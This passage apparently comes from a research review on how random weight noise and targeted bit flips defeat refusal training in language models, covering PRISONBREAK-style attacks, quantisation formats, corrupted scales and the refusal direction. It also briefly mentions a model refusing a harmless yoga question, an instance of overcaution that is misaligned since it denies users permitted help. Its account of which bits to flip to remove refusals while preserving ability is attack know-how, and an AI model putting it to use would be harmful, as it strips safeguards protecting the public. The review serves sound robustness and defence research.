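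One set of experiments added noise of the same size to every weight, without rescaling it by layer, so its distances aren't comparable with Peng's. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on AdvBench stayed perfect up to noise of 0.001 per weight, and scores for mathematics and general knowledge didn't change up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at 0.004 and to 0.11 at 0.0055. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but much narrower in an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Random damage therefore seems more likely in some model families than in others to leave a model that is still capable but complies with harmful requests.

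Model size also matters. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and they found that the basin was nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion-weight version as in the 7-billion-weight one.

Further training can shrink the basin. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, computed VISAGE along 100 random directions and got 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. They set the range of α separately for each model, so these scores can't be compared with Peng's. After fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless instructions, the scores fell to 57.0 and 52.8. The ASR with no noise rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama. A company's fine-tuned model may therefore tolerate less random weight error than the original release.

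### Typical and worst-case directions

The basins described so far were measured along random directions, so they reflect typical changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst change of the same length by repeatedly adjusting the direction to increase the loss as much as possible. In all three of their main models, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest change they tried.

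Random sampling is very unlikely to reveal a direction that bad. Chen and colleagues concluded from a large random sample, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged. The noise level at which this holds is less certain, because the paper gives the size of this basin as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different places. The test doesn't measure how bad the remaining directions are.

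Chen and colleagues also adapted a theorem that puts a limit on the damage from any change, however badly chosen. Suppose a model with random noise of size σ added to each weight responds safely to a share p of harmful requests. If someone then moves the underlying weights by a distance D, the noisy model still responds safely to at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) - D/σ )

of them, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the guarantee drops to one half when D reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. Random noise of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 251 in a model with 7 billion weights. The model can thus tolerate random movements some 65,000 times longer than the distance at which the guarantee has already dropped to one half. The bound is very cautious, and most changes longer than 0.004 do no harm, but nothing in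 the theorem rules out a harmful one.

A model's safety basin is anisotropic when its weights can move further in some directions than in others before the model becomes unsafe. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama-2-7B. They subtracted the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get an alignment direction, and fine-tuned the model on 10 to 500 harmful examples to get harmful directions. The model stayed safe over a much larger range along the alignment direction than along a harmful one. They call this shape a narrow safety basin.

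Yang and colleagues go further and argue that the dangerous directions are those perpendicular to the alignment direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity to the alignment direction averaged 0.00063 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones. Both are nearly perpendicular to it, yet Peng and colleagues found that models still refuse after moving a moderate distance in random directions. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction therefore can't be what makes a direction dangerous. The difference in safe range is better evidence, and it supports the narrower claim that the same distance can be safe in one direction and unsafe in another.

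Fine-tuning can quickly move the weights in unsafe directions. Peng and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from near zero to 90% on the same 80 prompts by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. Chen and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved Qwen2.5-7B in a direction with a narrower basin than random directions have.

### From smooth noise to flipped bits

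How much a bit flip changes the weights depends mostly on which bit flips. A layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights whose standard deviation is 0.02 has a norm of about 4,096 × 0.02, or 82.

- Flipping one exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.005 into 1.28. The layer moves by 1.275, or about 1.6% of its norm.
- Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight can turn -0.109 into -7,168. The layer moves by about 87 times its norm, while Peng and colleagues never moved a layer by more than half its norm.
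- Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of all 16.8 million FP16 weights moves the layer by less than 0.1% of its norm.

Even a few flipped bits can cause a large change, because a single flip can change a layer much more than millions of others combined.

A flip that moves the layer by only 1.6% can still do harm, because distance alone doesn't predict safety. Noise spreads the change over all 16.8 million weights, while a flip puts it all into one. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) show why this matters by flipping random bits in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, with its weights stored as INT8. Each bit in the model's main weight tables had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

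Liu and Chen then examined some of the failed trials and found single bits that could cause a collapse on their own. The faults they traced affected weights attached to the same input, number 706 in one layer. Its values reached about 6, while those of neighbouring inputs mostly stayed between -0.2 and 0.2. A layer multiplies each weight by its input, so an error in a weight changes the output in proportion to the size of that input.

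Suppose one input to the layer in the example above is 6 and the other 4,095 are about 0.1. A typical output is then about 0.18. The flip that adds 1.275 changes one output by about 0.13 if it hits a weight that multiplies an ordinary input, but by 7.65, more than 40 times the output's typical size, if it hits a weight that multiplies the large input. Random noise of the same total length changes each output by about 0.003.

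The OPT scan measured a collapse in general ability, not a loss of refusal. It couldn't have measured refusal, since OPT-125M has had no safety training. (Liu and Chen used it to motivate a defence that spreads large inputs over many weights.)

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, studied how larger models fail by flipping random bits in the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit and tested the models on competition mathematics and programming. At low rates, the faulty answers were mostly fluent text with bad reasoning. At higher rates, the models also switched languages or stopped partway through, and eventually they wrote only meaningless tokens. The change was more abrupt in programming, where all the faulty outputs were meaningless above a rate of 10⁻⁹.

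That rate is 300,000 times lower than the one most OPT trials survived. The models and tests differ, but the number format probably explains much of the gap. A model with 8 billion weights in a 16-bit floating-point format has 8 billion top exponent bits, so an error rate of 10⁻⁹ flips about eight of them on average. INT8 weights have no exponent bits. Of the failures Wen and colleagues describe, fluent text with bad reasoning seems the most worrying for safety, because a model in that state might also misjudge harmful requests, though they didn't test this.

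Random faults also seem to add up differently from smooth noise. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes experiments that injected random faults into a chip's instructions while models ran, with 4,000 runs per model. On average, 21.7% of runs with one fault gave abnormal results, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight. If each of eight faults independently had a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal result, 86% of runs would be abnormal, almost exactly the observed figure. This match is only rough evidence, because the percentages are averages over several models and the faults were in calculations, not stored weights. But it suggests that a handful of faults is risky mainly because any one of them might do damage on its own, rather than because their small effects accumulate.

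### Refusal under random flips

No published study appears to have measured how often random bit flips in stored weights make a safety-trained model stop refusing. The closest experiment, in Yamamoto and Matsuura's *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), corrupted the KV cache instead. This cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and a server can reuse one copy for every user with the same system prompt.

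Yamamoto and Matsuura gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt that made it a software company's support assistant and told it not to give medical advice. They then asked it 89 borderline medical questions, all of which it answered when the prompt didn't include that rule. They picked 30 random numbers in the cached system prompt and, in separate runs, flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit of each. They didn't flip exponent bits in this test because flips in the upper ones tend to make the output incoherent.

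Flipping the top mantissa bit changed 17% of the replies, but only 12 of the 2,670 replies broke the rule. Those 12 came from 11 of the 30 flips and involved just two questions. Each began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to the person's pillow or sleeping position. Changing only which requests the server processed together also changed 17% of replies, but none of those broke the rule. The intact model also sometimes seemed to break the rule on both questions when it answered repeatedly with some randomness, so the flips mainly affected already borderline cases.

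This is weak evidence about safety training. The refusals came from an instruction in the prompt, the requests were mild, and the errors were in temporary data rather than in the weights. A model trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions may refuse them by a much larger margin. On the other hand, the experiment left out the flips in exponent bits that change a number most.

Flipping certain bits in a model's weights can defeat its safety training and leave the model working. Coalson and colleagues reached attack success rates of 80–98% with at most 25 chosen flips. No one has measured how often random errors would do the same.

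## How refusal holds up under targeted bit flips

Most of what researchers know about how targeted bit flips affect refusal comes from *PRISONBREAK*, which appeared in December 2024 and was revised in October 2025. Coalson and colleagues attacked ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights: three versions of Vicuna, two each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and one of Tulu 3. For each model, they searched a copy of the weights, using gradients to estimate which flips would make harmful answers more probable. They made the flips in software and assumed that an attacker could flip any bit in memory.

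The team then gave each corrupted model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies. After 5 to 25 bit flips, the attack success rate ranged from 80.5% to 98.1% and averaged 89.6%. Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 1.3% to 86.8%.

General ability, measured on a set of abridged benchmarks, fell by only 2.3 points on average. MMLU scores fell by 0.8 points, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 5.6 points on average and by 12 in Llama-2-13B. Users would probably not notice the change in conversation, though they might if they relied on the model for arithmetic.

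For comparison, the team ran an earlier attack that edits the weights so the model can no longer represent the refusal direction. It reached a similar ASR on most models and reduced general ability slightly less, but it changed between 0.7 billion and 23.4 billion weights.

The flips work in combination. In Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate jumped at the sixth flip, reached 62.9% after ten and levelled off after about 20. Coalson and colleagues also found that two flips that each weaken refusals on their own may not do so together, because each one changes how the model responds to the next. By contrast, most of the damage from random faults seems to come from individual faults. A 7-billion-weight model in FP16 has 112 billion bits, and a random flip is equally likely to hit any of them, so an accident is very unlikely to reproduce one of these sets. Other sets might also work, but no one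 has estimated how many there are.

Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, using their own search program but guiding it with a measure from *PRISONBREAK*. With 25 flips, they raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B in FP16 from 4.4% to 79.2%, compared with 86.8% in the *PRISONBREAK* experiment. The same number of flips raised the ASR of two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, to 86.8% and 91.8%. The team reported no tests of general ability, so its results confirm that refusals fail but not that the models still work well afterwards.

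### What RLHF and DPO add

*PRISONBREAK* tested ten models with different kinds of safety training. Vicuna had only SFT, Llama 2 also had RLHF, Tulu 3 had SFT and DPO, and Llama 3 and Qwen2 had all three. The Vicuna models needed 5 to 20 flips, and the others needed 13 to 25. Coalson and colleagues attribute the difference to the additional training but call the gain in resilience marginal.

Even a marginal gain is hard to attribute to RLHF or DPO, because the model families differ in other ways too. Before any bits were flipped, an 8-bit version of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 already complied with about 12% of the requests, roughly nine times Llama-2-7B's rate, so it had fewer refusals to lose. The families may also differ before safety training starts. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes a test of three base models on 200 harmful requests. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them,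 the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%, perhaps because some developers now put safety examples into the pretraining data.

Tulu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and before preference training is public. The SFT checkpoint otherwise matches the final model. Coalson and colleagues searched for flips on the SFT checkpoint, then flipped the bits at the same locations in the final model. The attack success rate was 70.4%, compared with 86.8% for flips found directly on the final model. General ability didn't change.

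Preference training thus left most of the weakness in place. This fits with what the training objectives leave out, and floating-point arithmetic suggests another reason. Suppose a weight is 0.005 after SFT, preference training changes it to 0.0051, and a flipped exponent bit multiplies it by 256. The corrupted weight is then 1.28 in the SFT checkpoint and 1.31 in the final model. If preference training makes only small adjustments, the same flip has nearly the same effect before and after.

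The remaining 16-point gap may mean that preference training made the model slightly sturdier, or that flips chosen for one set of weights work less well on another. To tell these apart, researchers would have to search each checkpoint separately and compare how many flips each needs to reach the same ASR. The experiment also covers only one model, whose preference training was DPO. For RLHF with a reward model, the only evidence is the comparison between families, in which 25 or fewer flips were enough to break refusal in Llama 2, as in all the others. These results rule out strong protection from preference training in the models tested, but they don't show whether it gives a little protection or none.

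### Model size and related models

Earlier work on bit flips, mostly in image classifiers, suggested that larger networks are more robust, perhaps because they contain more redundant weights. In *PRISONBREAK*, size made no consistent difference. As size increased, the ASR fell slightly in Vicuna (from 93.1% at 7 billion weights to 90.6% at 13 billion), stayed the same in Llama 2, and rose in Qwen2 and Llama 3. The largest model, Llama-3-70B, had the highest ASR, 98.1%.

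Larger models had wider safety basins under random noise, but the two findings are compatible. A larger model may tolerate a typical error better, but it also gives an attacker more weights to choose from, and the attacker needs only a few vulnerable ones. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found neurons that could each switch off refusals when suppressed, in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. This suggests that refusal isn't spread out much more in larger models.

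The Tulu 3 experiment was one of four in which Coalson and colleagues searched for flips on one model and applied them to another:

| Flips found on | Applied to | What the two models share | ASR | ASR with flips found on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT only | Tulu 3 8B | everything except preference training | 70.4% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Llama-2-7B | architecture and pretraining | 49.1% | 86.8% |
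| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | architecture | 19.5% | 90.6% or 93.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | training methods, but not size | 16.4% | 93.1% |

The paper gives two figures for Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Flips carried over better from Vicuna to Llama 2 than between the two Vicuna versions, because Vicuna-7B-v1.5 started from the pretrained weights of Llama 2, whereas version 1.3 started from those of the original Llama. The last two transfers achieved little, since three of the intact models averaged 9.4%.

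Companies often fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. An attacker who knows which public model a company started from could look for flips on that model and try them on the private one. The Llama 2 result suggests that this would work about half the time even when the two models had entirely different fine-tuning.

Flips that damage general ability can also carry over to related models. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) took single-bit flips found on language models and applied them to vision-language models built on those same language models. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations tested. The experiment didn't cover refusals.

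### Flips in quantised models

The models in *PRISONBREAK*'s main experiment stored their weights in FP16, but many operators use quantised models. Zahran and colleagues therefore attacked their three models in FP8, INT8 and INT4 as well, with up to 150 flips. Intact, the models had ASRs between 3.8% and 17.6%. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, after 25 and 150 flips:

| Format | Llama-3.2-3B, 25 flips | 150 flips | Llama-3-8B, 25 flips | 150 flips | Phi-4-mini, 25 flips | 150 flips |
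|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 86.8 |
| INT4 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 41.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| INT8 | 51.6 | 86.2 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 32.1 | 79.9 |
| FP8 | 13.2 | 57.2 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 66.7 |

The paper's abstract summarizes these results as above 80% in FP16, below 50% in INT8 and below 20% in FP8 after 25 flips, and below 65% in FP8 after 150. A few of the detailed results fall just outside these limits. Overall, both 8-bit formats made the attack much harder, but with enough flips it succeeded against INT8 in every model and against FP8 in two out of three. INT4 helped much less, and in two of the models it hardly helped at all.

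Coalson and colleagues found a similar contrast in Vicuna-7B-v1.3. The attack success rate was between 89.3% and 93.1% in three floating-point formats, including bfloat16, but only 36.5% in INT8.

Coarser formats help mainly because they limit how far a flip can move a weight. Zahran and colleagues gave each row of weights its own scale, which maps the row's largest weight to roughly the largest number the format can hold. If the largest weight in a row is 0.1, no flip in INT8 or INT4 can push any weight in that row much beyond 0.1 in size, whereas FP16 weights have no such limit. FP8 weights are limited in the same way, despite the format's exponent bits, except when a flip produces a code that stands for an invalid number.

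This limit doesn't explain why INT8 held up much better than INT4, since the worst flip in both formats moves a weight by about the size of the largest weight in its row. Part of the apparent resistance may also come from the search rather than the model. Gradients describe the effect of small, smooth changes, but quantised weights can move only in steps, so Zahran and colleagues used the gradients of equivalent FP16 weights, which are less reliable guides to what a flip will do. A better search might find sets of flips that theirs missed.

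The team's other attack gives some evidence that FP8 also resists attacks that aren't limited to single flips. Each step of this attack could change a whole weight, often changing several bits at once. After 150 steps, Llama-3-8B in FP8 had an ASR of only 6.3%, while the other two FP8 models reached 56.6% and 62.9%.

Some of the low ASRs are ambiguous. The ASR of Llama-3.2-3B in FP8 fell from 14.5% to 2.5% after five flips, and that of Llama-3-8B in FP8 was zero after 100 flips. The flips either made these models more cautious or damaged their ability to write a usable harmful answer. A test of general ability would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

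An 8-bit model can lose its general ability after a few bit flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports an earlier attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. Zahran and colleagues targeted the refusals of the same model in INT8 and reached an ASR of only 44% after 50 flips. The two teams may have quantised the model differently, but it makes sense that breaking a model would take fewer flips than changing one of its behaviours.

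Quantising a model to 8 bits gives little protection if the model was corrupted before the conversion. Zahran and colleagues corrupted two FP16 models with 150 bit flips and then converted them to coarser formats. Conversion to FP8 or INT8 changed the ASR by less than 3 points. Conversion to INT4 cut it from 84.9% to 39.6% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 86.8% to 62.3% in Phi-4-mini.

Rounding probably accounts for INT4's effect. Suppose most weights in a row are about 0.02 and a flip has raised one of them to 1.28. The scale must grow to fit the corrupted weight. In INT8, one step is then about 0.01, and the ordinary weights roughly keep their values. In INT4, one step is about 0.18, so they all round to zero. This damage could easily disrupt the attack, and it could also disrupt the model's other abilities.

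### Corrupted scales

Zahran and colleagues flipped bits only in the quantised weights, not in the scales, where a single error can distort many weights at once.

*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults that turn a block of 16 neighbouring bytes into random data, placing them throughout the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B in nine formats. In the main simulation, the weights were corrupted only while the model read the prompt and were intact while it wrote its answer. The study did not choose faults for their effect, but the results show which stored numbers are the most dangerous to corrupt. It also disturbed real chips with electromagnetic pulses.

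The team counted how often a single fault produced at least ten more unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests than the intact model gave. In bfloat16, about 3% of randomly sampled faults did this in Llama and 13–14% in Gemma. In FP8, INT8 and INT4, none of 200 sampled faults did so in either model. Few of these 200 faults touched a scale, because scales take up little of the memory in these formats.

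When Horvath and colleagues deliberately put the random data into a scale, Gemma was much more vulnerable. Between 43% and 63% of the faults in its FP8, INT8 and INT4 scales now produced at least ten more unsafe answers, compared with between 0% and 15% in Llama. Many corrupted scales also stopped Llama from refusing, but most of the replies that replaced its refusals weren't harmful.

How exposed the scales are depends on the format. In FP8, fewer than one random block in a thousand touched a scale. In Q4_0, a 4-bit format that places an FP16 scale before every 32 weights, 89% of blocks did. NVFP4, another 4-bit format, has a scale for every 16 weights, but each of these is itself an 8-bit number with a limited range. No fault in one of them lowered refusals in either model. (NVFP4 also has one large scale for each table of weights, and this was as dangerous as the scale in FP8.)

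Quantisation can therefore make accidental errors less dangerous without giving much protection against an attacker who can alter the scales. The models tested were very small, and a targeted search that includes the scales might give different results on larger ones. The bfloat16 figures also give a rough idea of how often accidental weight errors might defeat refusals, although each fault garbled eight weights and most real bit flips affect only one.

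### Newer models

The models in *PRISONBREAK* are now old. No published study appears to have searched for bit flips that defeat refusals in a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, or in any leading model released in 2026. Writing out its reasoning might stop a model from complying with a harmful request, but the same corrupted weights would also produce that reasoning.

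Most recent work on targeted flips has not been aimed at safety training. Of the earlier attacks summarized in *TFL* (2026), only *PRISONBREAK* targets it. Another of these attacks severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with a single flip. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) used flips to manipulate agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack came close to its maximum success rate after about 40 flips. Newer models can evidently still be vulnerable to chosen flips, but these results don't show how many it would take to defeat their refusals.

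Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made such models produce outputs about 60 times their normal length, with fewer than four experts inactive on average. They didn't test refusals, but *RASET* (2026) found that retraining selected experts could weaken refusals while leaving the routing largely intact. This suggests that bit flips could target those experts, but retraining an expert changes many more weights than an attacker could flip.

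The most recent evidence concerns random faults. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B on AgentDojo, which measures how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Random bit faults barely changed the average rate, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% in the first model, from 2.6% to 3.0% in the second and from 51.3% to 49.7% in the third. In separate tests of harmful behaviour, faults made Qwen3.6-27B worse but had no consistent effect on the other two. Resisting hidden instructions isn't the same as refusing a user's harmful request, and an average over random faults is weak evidence of what the worst ones can do.

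### How much to trust the success rates

A model with an ASR of 90% may have given usable answers to fewer than 90% of the requests. In one comparison, Coalson and colleagues chose flips with a simpler method adapted from attacks on image classifiers. General ability fell by 15.5 points, and the models often repeated words such as "sure" instead of answering. HarmBench's classifier still counted many of these replies as harmful. On Llama-3-8B, the simpler method had a higher ASR than the main one, despite producing much worse answers. The main method also led to some repetition, but usually with harmful content alongside it. The high success rates in *PRISONBREAK* therefore seem to reflect a real loss of refusal, though the exact percentages are less certain.

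Different judges can also produce very different ASRs for the same replies. With the three judges Zahran and colleagues used, the ASR for an intact Llama-3-8B in FP8 was 3.8%, 3.1% and 59.7%. After 13 flips in INT4, the model's ASR was 35.2%, 52.2% and 73.0%.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured such errors on a set of labelled replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. If HarmBench's classifier had the same share of false alarms in *PRISONBREAK*, about 15 points of the average ASR of 89.6% would come from harmless replies. The three general-purpose language models that Gao tested caught only 6% to 65% of harmful replies. Even replies that a judge correctly flags as harmful in tone may be of little use. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that many supposed successes of other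 attacks contained invented or useless instructions.

The main results also assume that the attacker has the model's exact weights. This is realistic for a service that runs a public model, but outsiders don't have the weights of the leading commercial systems or, usually, of any closely related model. The weak transfer between distantly related models suggests that flips found on a public model would rarely work on these systems. An insider or a thief with a copy of the weights wouldn't need to rely on transfer.

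Real memory also limits which bits an attacker can flip, and the simulations don't include this limit. When Coalson and colleagues repeated the attack on a physical GPU with only a few flippable locations, five models still reached attack success rates of 69% to 91%.

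## Why refusal can fail while general ability survives

A model with a few chosen bit flips can answer harmful requests and still score almost normally on ordinary tests. To find out how, Coalson and colleagues looked inside corrupted models for the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its own output to the list. This list is the token's activation. In Llama-2-7B it has 4,096 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusals. They gave 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They recorded the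 activations at the tokens after the instruction, just before the model starts its reply, and took the difference between two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual instructions and keeps what separates the two groups. Each layer and token position gives its own r, so the team tested these candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that controlled refusals best while changing other behaviour least.

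A model that can no longer represent this direction largely stops refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations makes models refuse even harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction has little effect on a model's other abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a set of science questions changed by at most 1.5 points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to topics that models refuse.

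A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, although safety refusals resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of unclear or impossible requests. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies. In one, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusals. In the other, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal separately, at the tokens after it. Arditi and colleagues caution that their direction might represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

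### Inside the corrupted models

Coalson and colleagues computed the refusal direction of an intact Vicuna-13B-v1.5, then measured its cosine similarity to the model's activations on harmful requests under several kinds of attack. An optimised attack prompt lowered the similarity, and removing the direction from the model reduced it to zero. After the bit flips, however, the similarity stayed close to that of the intact model. The model answered the harmful requests even though the signal that normally precedes a refusal was still present.

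The team also compared Qwen2-7B's activations on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests using UMAP, a program that draws a two-dimensional map on which similar activations tend to lie close together. In the last layer of the bit-flipped model, activations for ordinary requests overlapped with those of the intact model, while activations for harmful requests formed a separate cluster. When the team removed the refusal direction instead of flipping bits, most harmful requests moved in among the ordinary ones.

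Coalson and colleagues suggest that the bit flips amplify activity that leads to responding but leave the model's recognition of harm intact. As a made-up example, suppose a harmful request gives a refusal a score of 5 and an answer a score of 3, and the model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. A refusal is then e² (about 7) times as likely as an answer. If the flips raise the answer's score to 8 and leave the refusal's score unchanged, an answer becomes e³ (about 20) times as likely as a refusal.

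This would also explain why general ability survives. The intact model already answers ordinary requests, so a stronger tendency to answer makes little difference to them. Standard benchmarks consist almost entirely of such requests.

The location of the flips gives some further support. Nearly all the effective flips changed an upper exponent bit, which made a weight much larger. More than a quarter were in value projections, a disproportionate share because only one of the seven large weight tables in each Llama 2 layer is a value projection. In attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, query and key tables determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and value tables determine what information it takes from them. Coalson and colleagues suggest that value tables have more to do with how a model responds, and query and key tables with how it recognises a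 request.

That division is fairly loose. Arditi and colleagues found that, in a small Qwen model, the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the user's instruction. That information passes through the value weights, so a bit flip there could also disrupt the model's recognition of harmful requests.

### How well the explanation holds up

This explanation is a hypothesis, and each plot behind it shows only one model. The refusal-direction plot comes from a Vicuna model whose safety training used only SFT, so the finding may not apply to models trained with RLHF or DPO.

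The separate cluster in the last layer is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations there almost directly determine the next token. The corrupted models often open their answers to harmful requests with the same few words, such as "Sure, here are". The last-layer activations for these requests could therefore cluster together even if the models no longer recognised the requests as harmful.

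Earlier layers give a more complicated picture. In the twelfth layer of Qwen2-7B, harmful requests in the bit-flipped model lay close to those in the model without a refusal direction, and away from those in the intact model. By layer 20 the two corrupted models had separated. The flips had evidently changed how the model processed harmful requests well before the last layer. Harmful and ordinary requests did remain apart in these middle layers, so some recognition probably survived. (Distances on a UMAP map are only a rough guide to distances between the activations themselves.)

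The refusal direction may also represent harmfulness rather than refusal. Its survival would then show that the corrupted model can still detect harmful requests, but the signal for refusing could have disappeared elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' result is evidence against this, because Coalson and colleagues measured the direction at the last token, after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal rather than harmfulness. But if several directions can control refusals, the bit flips might have suppressed some that nobody measured. A more direct test would be to strengthen the refusal direction in a corrupted model and see whether its refusals return.

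Fine-tuning seems to affect refusals in much the same way as bit-level corruption, though the evidence for both is limited. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argued that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but disturbs the late step that turns this recognition into a refusal.

### Why the effects of flips don't add up

Let D(A) be the amount by which flip A, on its own, makes harmful answers more probable. The effect of two flips together is

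D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B) + I(A, B)

where I is their interaction. If I were always zero, one could measure the danger of each bit separately and add the results. But two flips that each weaken refusals may not do so together, which means that I can be strongly negative. Coalson and colleagues, who saw this in preliminary experiments, called it the bit-flip onion effect but gave no figures for it.

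Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model refuses when its internal push towards answering is below 5, answers when it is between 5 and 12, and writes gibberish above 12. The push starts at 1. One flip that adds 6 would make the model comply while still writing coherently, but two such flips would raise the push to 13 and produce gibberish. One flip that adds 3 would have no visible effect, but two would raise the push to 7 and defeat the refusal. The second case resembles Llama-2-7B, where the attack success rate stayed low for several flips and then jumped at the sixth.

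Flips in successive layers can also multiply each other's effects. If a signal passes through two weights in turn, and one flip in each weight makes that weight 256 times larger, the signal grows by a factor of 65,536.

In *PRISONBREAK*, how useful a flip was depended on the flips already made. The most useful flips were more often in the model's final layers early in the search, and more often in the middle layers later. Coalson and colleagues interpret this as a shift from making the model comply to improving the quality of its harmful answers.

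Testing bits one at a time can therefore miss dangerous combinations. Testing every combination isn't possible, because the 112 billion bits of a 7-billion-weight model in FP16 form about 6 × 10²¹ pairs alone.

### A single flip can destroy general ability

General ability can fail after even fewer bit flips than *PRISONBREAK* used to break refusals, so that result does not show that refusals are unusually fragile. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) searched for the single most damaging flip in each of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In bfloat16, the intact models scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, and all seven scored 0% after one flip.

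MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%, and a score of zero means that the models no longer gave usable answers at all. Guo and colleagues considered only flips that kept the weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, so an enormous weight wasn't the cause. Flips found using MMLU in two of the models also reduced their scores to zero on school mathematics and on judging whether film reviews were positive.

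Depending on the model, the search found between 8 and 53 bits that could each push the MMLU score in bfloat16 below the level of guessing. The most damaging bits in Llama-3.1-8B were concentrated in one table of weights, but when the search excluded that table, it found 18 other bits elsewhere. INT8 helped somewhat, but one flip was still enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test when only the 8-bit weights were open to attack.

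These are the best results from three runs, each scored on only 100 questions, so they are weak evidence of what a typical chosen flip does. They do show that every model tested has single bits that are very damaging when flipped. Liu and Chen, who traced collapses under random errors to individual bits, call such bits single points of failure.

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* gives a better idea of how much the effects of chosen flips vary. The researchers took the 64 top-ranked bits from each of five search methods, most of them designed for flipping several bits together, and flipped each bit alone in three base models. For each flip, they converted only the affected weight matrix to INT8 and left the rest in bfloat16. The table totals the results across the five methods. The intact models' perplexity was between 8 and 14.

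| Model | Flips tested | MMLU accuracy fell by less than a tenth | MMLU accuracy fell by at least half | Perplexity of 1,000 or more |
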